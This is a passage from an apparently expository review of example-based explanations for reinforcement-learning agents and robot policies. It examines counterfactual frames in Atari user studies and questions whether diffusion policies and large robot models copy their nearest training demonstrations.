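Attempts to fix the problem made no noticeable difference. These included varying how much the image was shifted during optimisation, penalising extreme colours, changing the optimisation target, and retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork and with noisy images.

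Their explanation is that CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability. An agent can recognise a coin or an enemy from a small configuration of pixels because the game always draws its objects in much the same way. These shortcuts work on real frames, but feature visualisation searches through all possible images, including many that the game would never produce, and the shortcuts behave unpredictably on those.

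Hilton and colleagues therefore sampled a few thousand recorded frames from the agent's play and passed them through the network. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to combine the channels of one layer into 16 features, and displayed patches of the frames where each feature was most active. Many features now had a recognisable meaning, such as a coin, the left end of a platform or a character moving right.

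Some features remained ambiguous. Hilton and colleagues labelled one "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and put a question mark after another label. They also caution that a few small patches may give an incomplete picture of a feature. Showing only the patches with the strongest responses adds to this problem, because a feature may respond more weakly to other objects that those patches don't include. Real images made this network easier to interpret, but people still had to work out what the patches had in common.

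### Staying close to the query

One major advantage of generated counterfactuals over retrieved frames is that designers can build the method to keep them close to the original frame. A good generated frame changes only what affects the action. In Olson and colleagues' second study, people identified a flawed agent better with generated frames than with retrieved ones.

Huber, Olson and colleagues developed a simpler generator. They group recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then train a network to translate frames from one group to another, as other networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. The training has three objectives: the translated frame should look real, a classifier trained on the agent's choices should assign it to the target action, and translating it back to the original action should recover the original frame. The third objective discourages unnecessary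 changes.

For an ordinary Space Invaders agent, this generator left 97% of pixel values unchanged, compared with 89% for the older one. It also needs no access to the agent's internal layers. Huber and colleagues train it on recordings of the agent's play, after removing random actions and duplicate frames and balancing the number of frames for each action. Without this preparation, the generator's success rate for one Pacman agent fell from 59% to 45%.

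A generated frame is *valid* if the agent takes the target action when it receives that frame. Across five agents, the new generator's frames were valid in 46% to 70% of cases and the older one's in 17% to 28%. An agent choosing at random among five or six actions would pick the target 17% to 20% of the time. Some failures may occur because the four identical frames make every object appear motionless. Whatever the cause, a caption such as "here the agent would move right" would often be false. A program can avoid this by running the policy on each generated frame and discarding the failures, just as it can discard recorded frames whose actions were random.

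Huber and colleagues then tested whether their frames helped people understand three Pacman agents trained with different rewards. One earned most by eating blue ghosts, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third was rewarded for staying alive. Participants saw five game states per agent and had to identify the object that mattered most to it. The average score out of three was 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with frames from the older generator and 1.65 with frames from the new one. The score with the new generator was statistically significantly higher than both others.

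The difference between the groups may be inflated because the researchers removed inattentive people from only some of them. They recruited 30 people per group, then excluded seven from the group with the new generator and none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could only apply to people who had them. The counterfactuals also did not help people choose the better agent for a given goal, such as surviving longer.

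Counterfactuals also did not make people like the explanations more. Participants who saw none gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from those who saw the older generator's frames. Some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about artefacts. Real frames might have avoided those complaints, but the study did not test them.

### Counterfactuals the agent can reach

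A situation that can occur in the game may be unreachable from the current moment. In Space Invaders, a retrieved frame may show enemies that the player has already destroyed in the query, and no sequence of moves would bring them back within the same round.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, require counterfactuals to be reachable by play. Their program starts from the query and simulates possible sequences of actions, building a tree of the resulting states. It keeps the states in which the agent would choose the target action $a'$, and picks the one whose sequence of actions $S$ has the lowest value of

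$$\alpha R(S) + \beta F(S) + \gamma U(S)$$

$R$ is the number of actions needed to reach the state. $F$ is one minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself. $U$ is one minus the probability that the agent would choose $a'$ at the end, since chance events may change the outcome. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each part.

The $F$ term deals with a problem that can remain even when a state is realistic. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an agent that can open a door with either a red or a blue key. Someone asks why the agent isn't going to the door, and the program shows a state in which the agent has the red key and does go there. That state is possible, but if the agent always prefers the blue key, the answer is misleading about its behaviour. Frames from the agent's own play partly avoid this problem because the agent reached them through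 its own choices, apart from any random actions.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with Huber and colleagues' generator in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon on a 5 × 5 board with trees and walls in the middle column. All of RACCER's counterfactuals followed the rules of the game, compared with 76% of the generator's. The generator's share fell to 47% when the agent had only a tenth of the training. In the other game, which has simpler rules, both methods produced only realistic states.

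For fully trained agents, RACCER found a counterfactual in 75% of cases in the dragon game and 81% in the other, while the generator always produced something. Most of RACCER's failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation. A search through recorded play would probably fail in the same cases, but telling the user that the agent never takes that action there may be better than showing an invented picture.

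In a user study of the dragon game, 121 people remained after attention checks. Those who saw RACCER's counterfactuals later predicted the agent's actions with 76% accuracy, compared with 71% for those who saw generated ones. The difference was significant but small, and RACCER did not help people choose between two agents. Gajcin and Dusparic filtered the states to keep them realistic, so broken images probably don't explain the difference. Reachability could explain it, but RACCER's counterfactuals were also closer to the query and always led to the target action.

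The method needs a simulator that can start from the query, and its tree grows quickly when the agent has many actions or the counterfactual is many steps away. Neither grid world used game images, so it is unclear how well the method would work for Atari. A retrieval program could apply the same idea with less computation by first searching later frames in the query's episode. Any frame it found there would be real and reachable, because the agent later reached it.

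## Do nearest examples help people spot a faulty policy?

When Olson and colleagues tested nearest examples with Space Invaders, fewer people could identify the faulty agent after studying the retrieved frames than before. The drop was small enough to be chance, and parts of the design favoured the generated images shown to the other participants. In studies of image classifiers, similar examples have sometimes helped people catch errors, but they have also made people more willing to accept errors.

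### An agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people with no training in machine learning, about half of them undergraduates and the rest from the local community. Each person had to work out which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. Thirty studied retrieved frames, and the other thirty studied generated ones.

Olson and colleagues had trouble finding a suitable fault, because most were obvious or harmless. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half. One that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Removing the barriers from view had no effect, since the agent learned where they were. An agent that could not see the enemies never learned to play well. In the end, they masked the part of the screen containing the player's green ship. This agent took 160 million game steps to train, but its average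 score was almost the same as the normal agent's.

The researchers decided against a more common test, in which people predict the agent's next action. In earlier research on game-playing agents, people given explanations sometimes did worse at this than random guessing would have, because the agents succeeded in ways people found unintuitive.

Participants played the game for five minutes, then watched one complete episode from each agent without knowing which agent was which. In both videos, the agent dodged every bullet and cleared all the enemies. Participants said which agent had a malfunction, or that they couldn't tell. They also said which objects it was blind to: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

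After a tutorial, participants studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent in random order, and spent at least 30 seconds on each. Each explanation showed the original frame, a frame in which the agent would act differently, and a copy of the original with the differences highlighted in blue. For each one, participants ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. They then saw a chart totalling their ticks for each agent and answered the two original questions again. They could not go back to the videos or the individual explanations.

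Both groups saw explanations of the same 20 moments. A program chose the moments with a rule based on the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is low when one action is much more likely than the others and high when the probabilities are nearly equal:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{a} \pi(A(s), a) \log \pi(A(s), a)$$

The chosen moments were more than ten time steps apart, so that they came from different stages of the episode. For the retrieval group, the program searched its 25 million frames of play data for the nearest unlike neighbour, using Euclidean distance in the agent's latent representation.

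### How many people found the fault

| | Retrieved frames: before | Retrieved frames: after | Generated frames: before | Generated frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent | 19 | 14 | 17 | 27 |
| Picked the normal agent | 9 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Couldn't tell | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Named the exact fault | 0 | 5 | 0 | 18 |

The generated frames helped. Almost everyone who saw them correctly identified the faulty agent, and 60% worked out that it could not see its ship. With retrieved frames, the share who identified the faulty agent fell from 63% to 47%, and only 17% named the fault. Olson and colleagues concluded that giving no explanation is better than giving a bad one.

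In the retrieval group, correct answers fell by five and "couldn't tell" answers rose by five, while the number of people who picked the wrong agent did not change. Among those who named an agent, 68% were right before the explanations and 61% afterwards. Retrieved frames therefore seem to have mainly made people less sure, rather than leading them to the wrong agent. The difference matters when people test an agent before deploying it, because an undecided tester can ask for more tests, but a confident, mistaken one may approve a faulty agent.

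The 17% figure for the exact fault is hard to interpret because it is close to what guessing would produce. Someone who guessed would pick the right agent half the time and the right object a quarter of the time, so they would get both right 12.5% of the time. If 30 people guessed, at least five would get both right in about a third of such studies. The result is therefore not good evidence that the retrieved frames helped people identify the fault.

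But nobody in either group named the fault after watching the videos, although guessing should have produced seven or eight correct answers among the 60. The videos seem to have misled people, perhaps because an agent that dodges every bullet appears to be tracking its ship's position. Olson and colleagues report that the improvement from zero to five correct answers was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

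### Is the drop real?

Olson and colleagues report two p-values for the retrieval group that seem to contradict each other. They write that participants identified the faulty agent significantly more often with either kind of explanation, with p = 0.0009 for retrieved frames. Elsewhere, they report that the number of correct answers fell from 19 to 14, with p = 0.1432, so the first statement cannot be right as worded.

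The counts suggest where the smaller value came from. A chi-square test adds up the squared differences between observed counts $O$ and expected counts $E$, each divided by the expected count. Using the answers before the explanations as the expected counts gives, for retrieved frames,

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E} = \frac{(14-19)^2}{19} + \frac{(9-9)^2}{9} + \frac{(7-2)^2}{2} \approx 13.8$$

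This corresponds to p = 0.0010, very close to the reported value. The same calculation for generated frames gives p = 0.0011, exactly as reported. The test therefore seems to have been for any change in the pattern of answers, regardless of direction. Nearly all of the total for retrieved frames (12.5 of 13.8) comes from the increase in people who couldn't tell. The calculation is also unreliable, because it treats the earlier answers as exact probabilities and one of the expected counts is only 2.

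A better test would compare each person's two answers and count only the people who switched between the right answer and any other. If the explanations had no effect, switches in the two directions would be equally likely. Olson and colleagues do not report how many people switched in each direction, but the totals limit the possible counts. In the retrieval group, the clearest possible evidence of harm would be five people switching away from the right answer and none towards it, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Any other combination with the same totals gives a higher p-value, so the drop cannot be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

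The gain from generated frames is statistically significant by the same test. Only three people lacked the right answer at the end, so at most three can have switched away from it. Even if all three did, 13 people switched towards it, and p is about 0.02. After the explanations, 27 people in the generated-frame group answered correctly, against 14 in the retrieved-frame group (p < 0.001 by Fisher's exact test). The study is good evidence that these generated frames helped more than these retrieved frames did, but weak evidence that retrieved frames do harm.

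### Why the retrieved frames were confusing

Olson and colleagues mainly blame the inconsistent quality of the retrieved frames. Some came from just after the game had reset. Others had many more or many fewer enemies than the query, or an extra alien on the opposite side of the screen from the ship. In these cases, the highlights covered much of the image. One participant wrote that they couldn't tell which highlight belonged to which image, and another was not sure how the second frame related to the decision to move or shoot.

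The most damaging frames were those in which the faulty agent's ship had moved, which happened often. The faulty agent's network never received the ship's position, so the position had no direct effect on the numbers the program compared in its search. Two frames could therefore be close neighbours with the ship in quite different places.

Someone who understood the search could have taken a ship that kept changing place as a clue that the agent ignored it. But the tutorial encouraged the opposite conclusion. The facilitator told participants that the second frame showed the smallest change that would make the agent act differently, and that the highlights showed where the agent was looking for change. These instructions made a moved ship suggest that the agent paid close attention to its ship. The faulty agent's ship never moved in the generated frames, so there the same instructions led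 people towards the right answer.

The tutorial's example made this worse. It showed a self-driving car that is about to turn right but would go straight on if a tree fell across the turning. Apart from the tree, the two pictures were identical. The example introduces generated counterfactuals well but retrieved frames poorly, because most differences between retrieved frames are accidental. Olson and colleagues publish only one tutorial script, so the retrieval group probably got no warning about such differences.

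Still, every participant in both groups said the explanations were useful, while only one of the 60 said the videos were. Yet 36 of the 55 people who named an agent after the videos were right, somewhat better than guessing. A user satisfaction survey would not have shown that one kind of explanation worked far better than the other.

### An uneven comparison

Olson and colleagues chose the alternative action differently for each program. For the retrieval program, they used the action from the nearest frame with a different action. For the generator, they used the action, other than doing nothing, that required the largest change in its latent space. They did this to get the best images from each method, because the generator's smallest changes were often invisible and the largest changes would have made the retrieved frames look even less like the query.

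The two groups therefore saw answers to different questions. In one published example, the faulty agent is moving left and shooting, and the retrieved frame shows it moving left without shooting. A generated example for the same agent contrasts moving left and shooting with moving right. People seem more likely to learn something about the ship's position from a contrast between two directions than from one between shooting and holding fire.

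Olson and colleagues also did not adjust the retrieval method to match the doubled weight $\lambda$ in the faulty agent's generator. Participants who saw generated frames may therefore have noticed that the changes looked bigger for one agent, whatever the changes were. This would not explain how 18 people named the ship, but it could have helped some of them tell the agents apart.

The retrieval program had another weakness, because some of the stored actions were random. If the agent acted at random as often as in the generator's recordings, about one frame in six would be labelled with an action that the policy had not preferred. A search for the nearest frame with a different action is especially likely to return one of these, because the policy makes the same choice in all the closest frames around most queries, and those with a different label tend to be random. Such a frame is not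 a meaningful counterfactual, since the agent would have preferred the original action there too. Olson and colleagues do not mention removing these frames.

The other group's labels may also have been unreliable. Huber and colleagues later found that frames from this kind of generator often failed to make an agent take the intended action. If that was also true in this study, people found the fault with the help of images whose labels were often wrong. They may have found it by seeing which objects changed and which stayed still, rather than by learning what the agent would really do.

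All 30 people in the retrieval group saw the same 20 frames, from one episode per agent. More participants would make the results for those frames more certain but would not show whether a different set of frames would work better. No group answered twice without seeing an explanation, so the effect of having more time to think is unknown. The study covers one game, one fault and one unlike neighbour per query. It did not test like neighbours, or several neighbours at once, which might have shown that the faulty agent's ship could be anywhere.

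### Like neighbours for image classifiers

Research on image classifiers offers more evidence about like neighbours. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested them on 320 laypeople. Each participant saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, measured by Euclidean distance in the network's last convolutional layer. Others saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the photograph that mattered for the label.

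The photographs came from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 everyday categories, or Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. A third were adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap (Grad-CAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
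| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people who saw neighbours did best, and their advantage over Grad-CAM and the main-object heatmap was statistically significant. Everyone saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question, so the gain came from showing the *nearest* examples, not just from showing what the class looks like. Eleven machine learning researchers did a similar test, and the six who saw neighbours scored 76.7%, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM. These groups are too small to support much of a conclusion on their own.

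The neighbours often helped people spot mistakes by being a bad match. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the program retrieved only lorikeets because it filtered by the predicted class, and people could see that the lorikeets' blue and orange plumage was different from the bee-eater's. Neighbours also helped people accept correct but uncertain labels, for example by giving a clear view of an animal that was partly hidden in the photograph.

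On dog images, people were significantly less accurate with the neighbours than with the confidence score alone. The nearest images often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, and most laypeople could not tell the two apart. On adversarial photographs of dogs, neighbours and heatmaps both tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

These results depend on how often the classifier was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues chose equal numbers of correctly labelled, mislabelled and adversarial photographs, so the label was wrong about two thirds of the time. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dogs. Except for the main-object heatmap, explanations made people more likely to accept labels in general, which lowered their accuracy because most labels were wrong.

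Nguyen and colleagues then left out the adversarial photographs and reweighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs in the original dataset. On dogs, people who saw neighbours were now the most accurate, at 82.9%. A program that accepted or rejected the classifier's labels using a fixed confidence threshold scored 81.1%. People who saw only the confidence score, or the score with a heatmap, were about 76% accurate. The same explanations therefore seem to help when the classifier is usually right and do harm when it is usually wrong, and someone looking for faults is interested in the cases where it is wrong.

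### Examples can persuade without improving decisions

Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other explanations, but that is an advantage only when the decision being explained is good.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, measured persuasion separately from understanding. Their participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and received advice from a fictitious program to take a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. One group saw rules, such as a temperature above which the advice would change. Another saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which the opposite advice had. These were in effect a like neighbour and an unlike neighbour, though the researchers wrote them by hand. A third group saw no explanation.

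In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations and then predicted the program's advice in 30 new ones, naming the factor that decided it. Rules improved understanding slightly. In the second experiment, another 45 people chose doses themselves. They first practised on 18 situations, and feedback showed that the advice was wrong in six. In the next 30 situations, both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

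Each experiment had three groups of only about 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that both kinds of explanation failed because they describe a single decision, not the general reasoning behind the program's advice. A retrieved frame has the same limitation.

Examples also affect how people judge mistakes. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments in which a total of 349 people judged a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. In both experiments, people rated the network's wrong answers as more correct if they also saw similar training examples.

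This leniency may be partly justified. If someone writes a 9 that looks like a 4, a neighbour labelled 4 shows why the network misclassified it, and an understandable mistake is arguably less worrying than a bizarre one. But almost any error can look understandable next to its nearest example, because the program chose that example for its similarity.

In a series of controlled studies, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021, *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*) found that people's trust in the network as a whole fell once more than 4% of its answers were wrong, but that examples affected only their perception of errors. A person who looks through examples may therefore excuse individual mistakes without noticing any change in their overall opinion of the system, so asking how much they trust it would not reveal the effect.

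Results from medicine are more favourable. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that example-based methods had the most consistently positive results, across 11 studies. In one of these, 16 clinicians saw similar cases instead of a heatmap and became more accurate, especially the specialists, without becoming complacent. But the review's strongest evidence for examples is a study in which 118 people saw generated counterfactuals, and the measures it lists for that study include trust and satisfaction with the explanation. This evidence supports examples in general more than it supports retrieved ones.

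### From labels to actions

The classifier studies suggest that like neighbours can expose a wrong decision, but this depends on where the stored labels come from. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, people had labelled the training images. An image labelled "lorikeet" did show a lorikeet, so a mismatch with the query was evidence against the classifier.

A memory of human demonstrations is similar, because a person chose each action. If a robot arm closes its gripper too early, the nearest demonstration in which a person closed the gripper may show the object already between the fingers, which lets the viewer see what is wrong.

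Play data offers no such check, because its labels are the policy's own actions. If a policy always closes the gripper too early, the memory is full of similar mistakes, and the like neighbour will match the query very well. The match shows that the behaviour is consistent, but a viewer could easily take it as a sign that the behaviour is correct. The leniency towards errors seen in the digit experiments may well be stronger here, since the example contains the same error as the query.

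Actions are also harder to judge than labels. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a lorikeet, but whether moving left in Space Invaders is good, bad or irrelevant depends on what happens over the next few seconds. The results for dogs are probably a better guide to judging actions than the results for everyday objects, because viewers often lack the knowledge to see why two situations differ. Among clinicians, specialists benefited most from similar cases, and people who have operated a robot may likewise be the best judges of the nearest examples for its actions.

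Van der Waa and colleagues' examples showed whether the earlier advice had turned out to be correct, which a retrieved frame does not. Recordings of play contain similar information, because a program can show the seconds that followed the retrieved frame and whether the agent scored or lost a life. This would give the viewer a reason to doubt an action that the agent repeats. It might not prevent over-reliance, since people in the insulin study followed bad advice even though their examples included outcomes. But in every similar example they saw, the same advice had proved correct, whereas a search of an unfiltered record of a faulty policy's play would also return cases in which the same action had ended badly.

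## Do learned policies act by copying their nearest training example?

Some policies come close to copying their nearest training example. Diffusion policies trained on a few dozen demonstrations often reproduce one recorded movement almost exactly, though not always the one whose image is most similar to the policy's current image. Other policies trained on the same demonstrations blend several recorded movements. In experiments with much more data, the copying largely disappears.

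How much a nearest example can explain depends on whether the policy copies its training examples. If the policy works like a lookup table, the retrieved demonstration is close to being the reason for the action, because the robot is repeating what a person did in that recording. If the policy has learned a general rule, such as moving the gripper towards the cup wherever it is, the demonstration only illustrates the rule, and many others would do so equally well.

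### Policies that look up demonstrations by design

VINN, an early example of control by lookup, is a robot policy that averages the actions of its nearest training examples. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* reported that VINN improved on standard visual imitation methods. According to *DiffClone* (2024), a paper on imitation learning for robots, VINN's encoder learns through BYOL, which trains a network to give similar vectors to differently altered copies of one image.

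VINN is meant mainly for small sets of demonstrations and a single task. Adding a demonstration is easy because the program only has to store it, but the encoder does not adapt when the scene changes drastically. VINN shows that lookup can be good enough for a robot with few demonstrations, but it does not show that policies without a lookup step do something similar internally.

More recently, Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, built a policy that blends stored demonstrations in a more elaborate way. It retrieves several stretches of demonstration and looks for weights $g$ that make their recorded histories add up to the robot's own recent history $z$:

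$$g^* = \arg\min_{\sum_i g_i = 1} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Hg - z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert g \rVert$$

Each column of $H$ is one recorded history of observations and actions, and $\lambda$ penalizes extreme weights. The policy applies the same weights to the actions that followed those histories, then adds a small correction computed from the same demonstrations.

The weights can be negative. Suppose two recorded histories have the values 1 and 2, and the robot's current history has the value 2.5. With $\lambda = 0$, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5, since $-0.5 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 2 = 2.5$. If the recorded actions were 10 and 14, the policy outputs $-0.5 \times 10 + 1.5 \times 14 = 16$, which nobody demonstrated. A viewer who saw both demonstrations and their weights could follow this calculation, but a viewer who saw only the nearest demonstration would expect an action of 14. So even when a policy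 does act from stored examples, the nearest one may be only part of the reason for its action.

### A diffusion policy that replays its demonstrations

A *diffusion policy* is a neural network that generates an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions output together. It starts with random numbers and removes noise from them in steps, guided by the current observation, without searching the training data.

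He et al. wanted to explain why such policies work so well when they typically have over 100 million parameters but learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. People also train them well past the point where the error on unseen demonstrations starts to rise, which normally means that a network is memorising its training data and will do badly on anything new. He et al. proposed that the policies work because they memorise. On their account, the network finds the training image closest to the current one in a latent space and retrieves the actions recorded with it.

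To test this, they trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup using 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. The positions were evenly spaced across the work area, except for an empty square in the middle. A fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist provided the images.

They measured copying by comparing the path the policy produced with every path in the training data:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{output}, \text{nearest sequence})}{d(\text{nearest sequence}, \text{second-nearest sequence})}$$

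Each distance $d$ is the average gap between matching points on two paths. If the output is on average 0.5 cm from the nearest training sequence, and the nearest and second-nearest sequences are 10 cm apart, then $S = 1 - 0.5/10 = 0.95$. An output halfway between the two gives 0.5, and a perfect copy gives 1. The score does not measure success, since a robot that perfectly replays the wrong demonstration also scores 1.

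With the cup in its training positions, $S$ was close to 1. This is weak evidence of copying, because a policy that had learned a general rule would also move to those positions much as the demonstrator did.

Cups placed between the training positions are a better test, because a policy that generalises should aim somewhere between the demonstrated positions. Instead, the output closely matched one of the four demonstrations around the cup. He et al. attribute the variety in the policy's behaviour to slight randomness in which sequence it recalls, so the recalled sequence is not always the nearest one. A program that searches by image might therefore show the viewer one of the four demonstrations while the robot replays another. For this kind of policy, comparing the output with the stored actions would be a more direct way to find the demonstration it copied.

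He and colleagues then put the cup back in a training position and tried the seven altered scenes described earlier, including those that replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced sequences that closely matched the training data, and it seemed to fall back on one or two training sequences when the images were unfamiliar. It matched the demonstration for the cup's actual position in five of the seven scenes and a different demonstration in the other two.

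The wrist camera still provided a normal view in the cat and dog tests, which makes those results less surprising. When the cup has not moved, a good policy should ignore an added object and repeat the demonstrated grasp, whether or not it memorises. The two mismatches are more revealing, because a policy that had learned to find cups might have moved erratically or stopped, but this one made a complete, practised movement towards the wrong place.

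$S$ also depends on how far apart the demonstrations are. A deviation of 0.5 cm gives $S = 0.95$ when the gap is 10 cm, but $S = 0.5$ when the gap is 1 cm. Scores from sparse and dense training sets are therefore not directly comparable.

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues held back a third of the demonstrations and found the point in training where the error on that third was lowest. At that point, the policy still could not reproduce the movements it had been trained on. The researchers concluded that accurate movement requires overfitting. But the result could also mean that this error is a poor guide to when to stop training. It measures how well the network predicts noise, which is often a poor indicator of how well a robot performs, according to *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026).

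### Replacing the network with a lookup table

If the diffusion policy is in effect a lookup table, a real lookup table should perform about as well. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its encoder turns the two camera images, with or without the arm's position, into a short vector. They trained the encoder by *contrastive learning*, which pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of the same frame and pushes apart those of different frames. The robot then follows the demonstration with the closest vector, unless the similarity is below the threshold described earlier.

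| | Found the right demonstration, familiar positions | Completed the grasp, familiar positions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 2.65 s |
| ALT (images only, threshold 0.75) | 100% | 100% | 0.009 s |
| Nearest image by pixels | 100% | 63.3% | 0.09 s |

ALT was also far smaller, at 45.5 MB compared with 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy. It chose the right demonstration in all five of the altered scenes that it did not flag as unfamiliar. The diffusion policy cannot flag unfamiliar scenes, so it would have acted on its two mismatches.

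The comparison shows that a lookup is sufficient for this task, but not that the diffusion policy performs one, since two programs can grasp the same cups by different methods. There is stronger evidence for a lookup in the fact that the diffusion policy reproduced whole demonstrated paths when the cup was somewhere else. But that evidence still concerns only outputs, and nobody located a stored table in the network or showed that its internal distances determine which path it recalls.

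*Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a later version of the paper, extends the comparison to three kinds of policy trained on the same data. The diffusion policy again memorised. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), another imitation-learning method, produced movements between the demonstrated ones but did badly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a VLA with extensive pretraining, could also produce intermediate movements and was more robust. In their conference slides, He and colleagues describe GR00T's behaviour in unfamiliar scenes as a mixture of interpolation and memorisation.

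A small training set therefore does not make every policy copy its nearest training example. If ACT produces a movement between two demonstrations, showing only the nearer one as "the reason" leaves out the other, though the same picture might correctly explain the diffusion policy's movement.

### How far retrieval gets on a benchmark for large robot policies

Modern VLAs are much larger than the policy in the cup experiment, and people often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The best VLAs complete more than 95% of the tasks. Grachev and colleagues asked how much of this success requires more than the demonstrations.

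They answered it with a policy that only retrieves. It ranks the stored observations by the weighted distance $d(q, i)$ described earlier, which also takes account of the time since the task began. It then gives each of the $k$ nearest entries a weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(-d(q,i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(-d(q,j)/\tau)}, \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_i \alpha_i \, a^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the action chunk that followed entry $i$, and $\hat{a}$ is the chunk the robot carries out. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how strongly the nearest entries dominate.

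For example, suppose three entries are at distances 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and $\tau = 0.5$. Their weights are about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. If the gripper moved forward by 2, 4 and 3 cm in those demonstrations, the robot moves it by about 2.8 cm. The nearest entry has the largest weight, but its action differs from the output by about 0.8 cm.

The full version used 13 neighbours and gave less weight to those whose actions disagreed with the main group. This avoids, for instance, averaging a movement to the left of an obstacle with one to the right. Grachev and colleagues did not train a policy, but they did use image and text encoders that other researchers had trained. They also tuned settings such as $k$ on some of the benchmark's starting states. The tuning seems to have made little difference, since success was 91.6% on the states not used for tuning and 91.7% overall.

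They compared this policy with nine public VLAs on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts at each. They also used 420 variants from LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, background, instruction, image noise, object layout or the robot's starting pose. Retrieval succeeded in 91.7% of attempts on LIBERO and 82.4% on LIBERO-Plus. This drop of 9.3 percentage points was the smallest of any policy they tested, and only two VLAs did better on LIBERO-Plus.

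Much of this success depended on averaging. When the robot replayed only the nearest demonstration, it succeeded in 78.6% of attempts on LIBERO. The choice of representation mattered even more. With small raw images instead of the encoder's vectors, success fell to 57.2%. Without the instruction, it fell to 64.6%, mainly because success on a group of ten tasks set in the same scene dropped from 97.6% to 8.8%.

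These results show that a robot can complete most LIBERO tasks by finding similar moments in the demonstrations and repeating what happened next. A high LIBERO score is therefore not good evidence that a VLA has learned anything more general, and it isn't evidence that the VLA works by retrieval either.

### Do the large policies use a lookup internally?

Grachev and colleagues compared actions as well as success rates. At each state a VLA reached while attempting a task, they retrieved the eight nearest demonstration frames from the same task, averaged their action chunks, and compared the result with the VLA's chunk. They measured agreement with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the retrieved actions predict the VLA's actions no better than a constant average would.

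The retrieved average predicted the actions of eight VLAs with an $R^2$ between 0.63 and 0.93. The ninth was left out because it expresses its actions in a different form. The same method predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations with an $R^2$ of 0.78, so five of the eight VLAs were closer to the retrieved average than the demonstrators were.

An $R^2$ of 0.93 does not prove copying, because a policy that had learned a general rule could score just as high. People never perform a movement exactly the same way twice, so each demonstration contains some random variation. Averaging eight demonstrations removes most of it. A policy that had learned the typical movement without remembering any particular demonstration would also lack this variation, so it would match the average better than any new demonstration could.

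A second measurement is more informative. Grachev and colleagues found the training chunk closest to each VLA chunk and computed the squared error between them. The median error was 0.62 to 0.99 times that for held-out demonstrations, depending on the VLA. A policy that replayed stored chunks exactly would have an error close to zero. Again, a simple model shows that a policy can get a ratio below 1 without copying. If each demonstrated action varies around a typical one with variance $\sigma^2$, two demonstrations differ by an average squared error of $2\sigma^2$, while a policy that outputs the typical action differs from a demonstration by only $\sigma^2$, which gives a ratio of 0.5. This is only a rough guide because it ignores the effect of picking the closest chunk, but the measured ratios look more like those of a policy that outputs typical actions than one that replays recordings.

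Another way to test the lookup idea is to search with the VLA's own image vectors. Grachev and colleagues did this for all nine models after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on the demonstrations for these tasks. If a VLA chooses its actions by finding the nearest frame in those vectors, a lookup that does the same should succeed about as often as the VLA.

| Model | Full VLA: LIBERO | Full VLA: LIBERO-Plus | Lookup with its vectors: LIBERO | Lookup with its vectors: LIBERO-Plus |
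|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% | 81.8% | 65.7% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% | 91.4% | 81.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9% | 80.2% | 87.6% | 66.4% |
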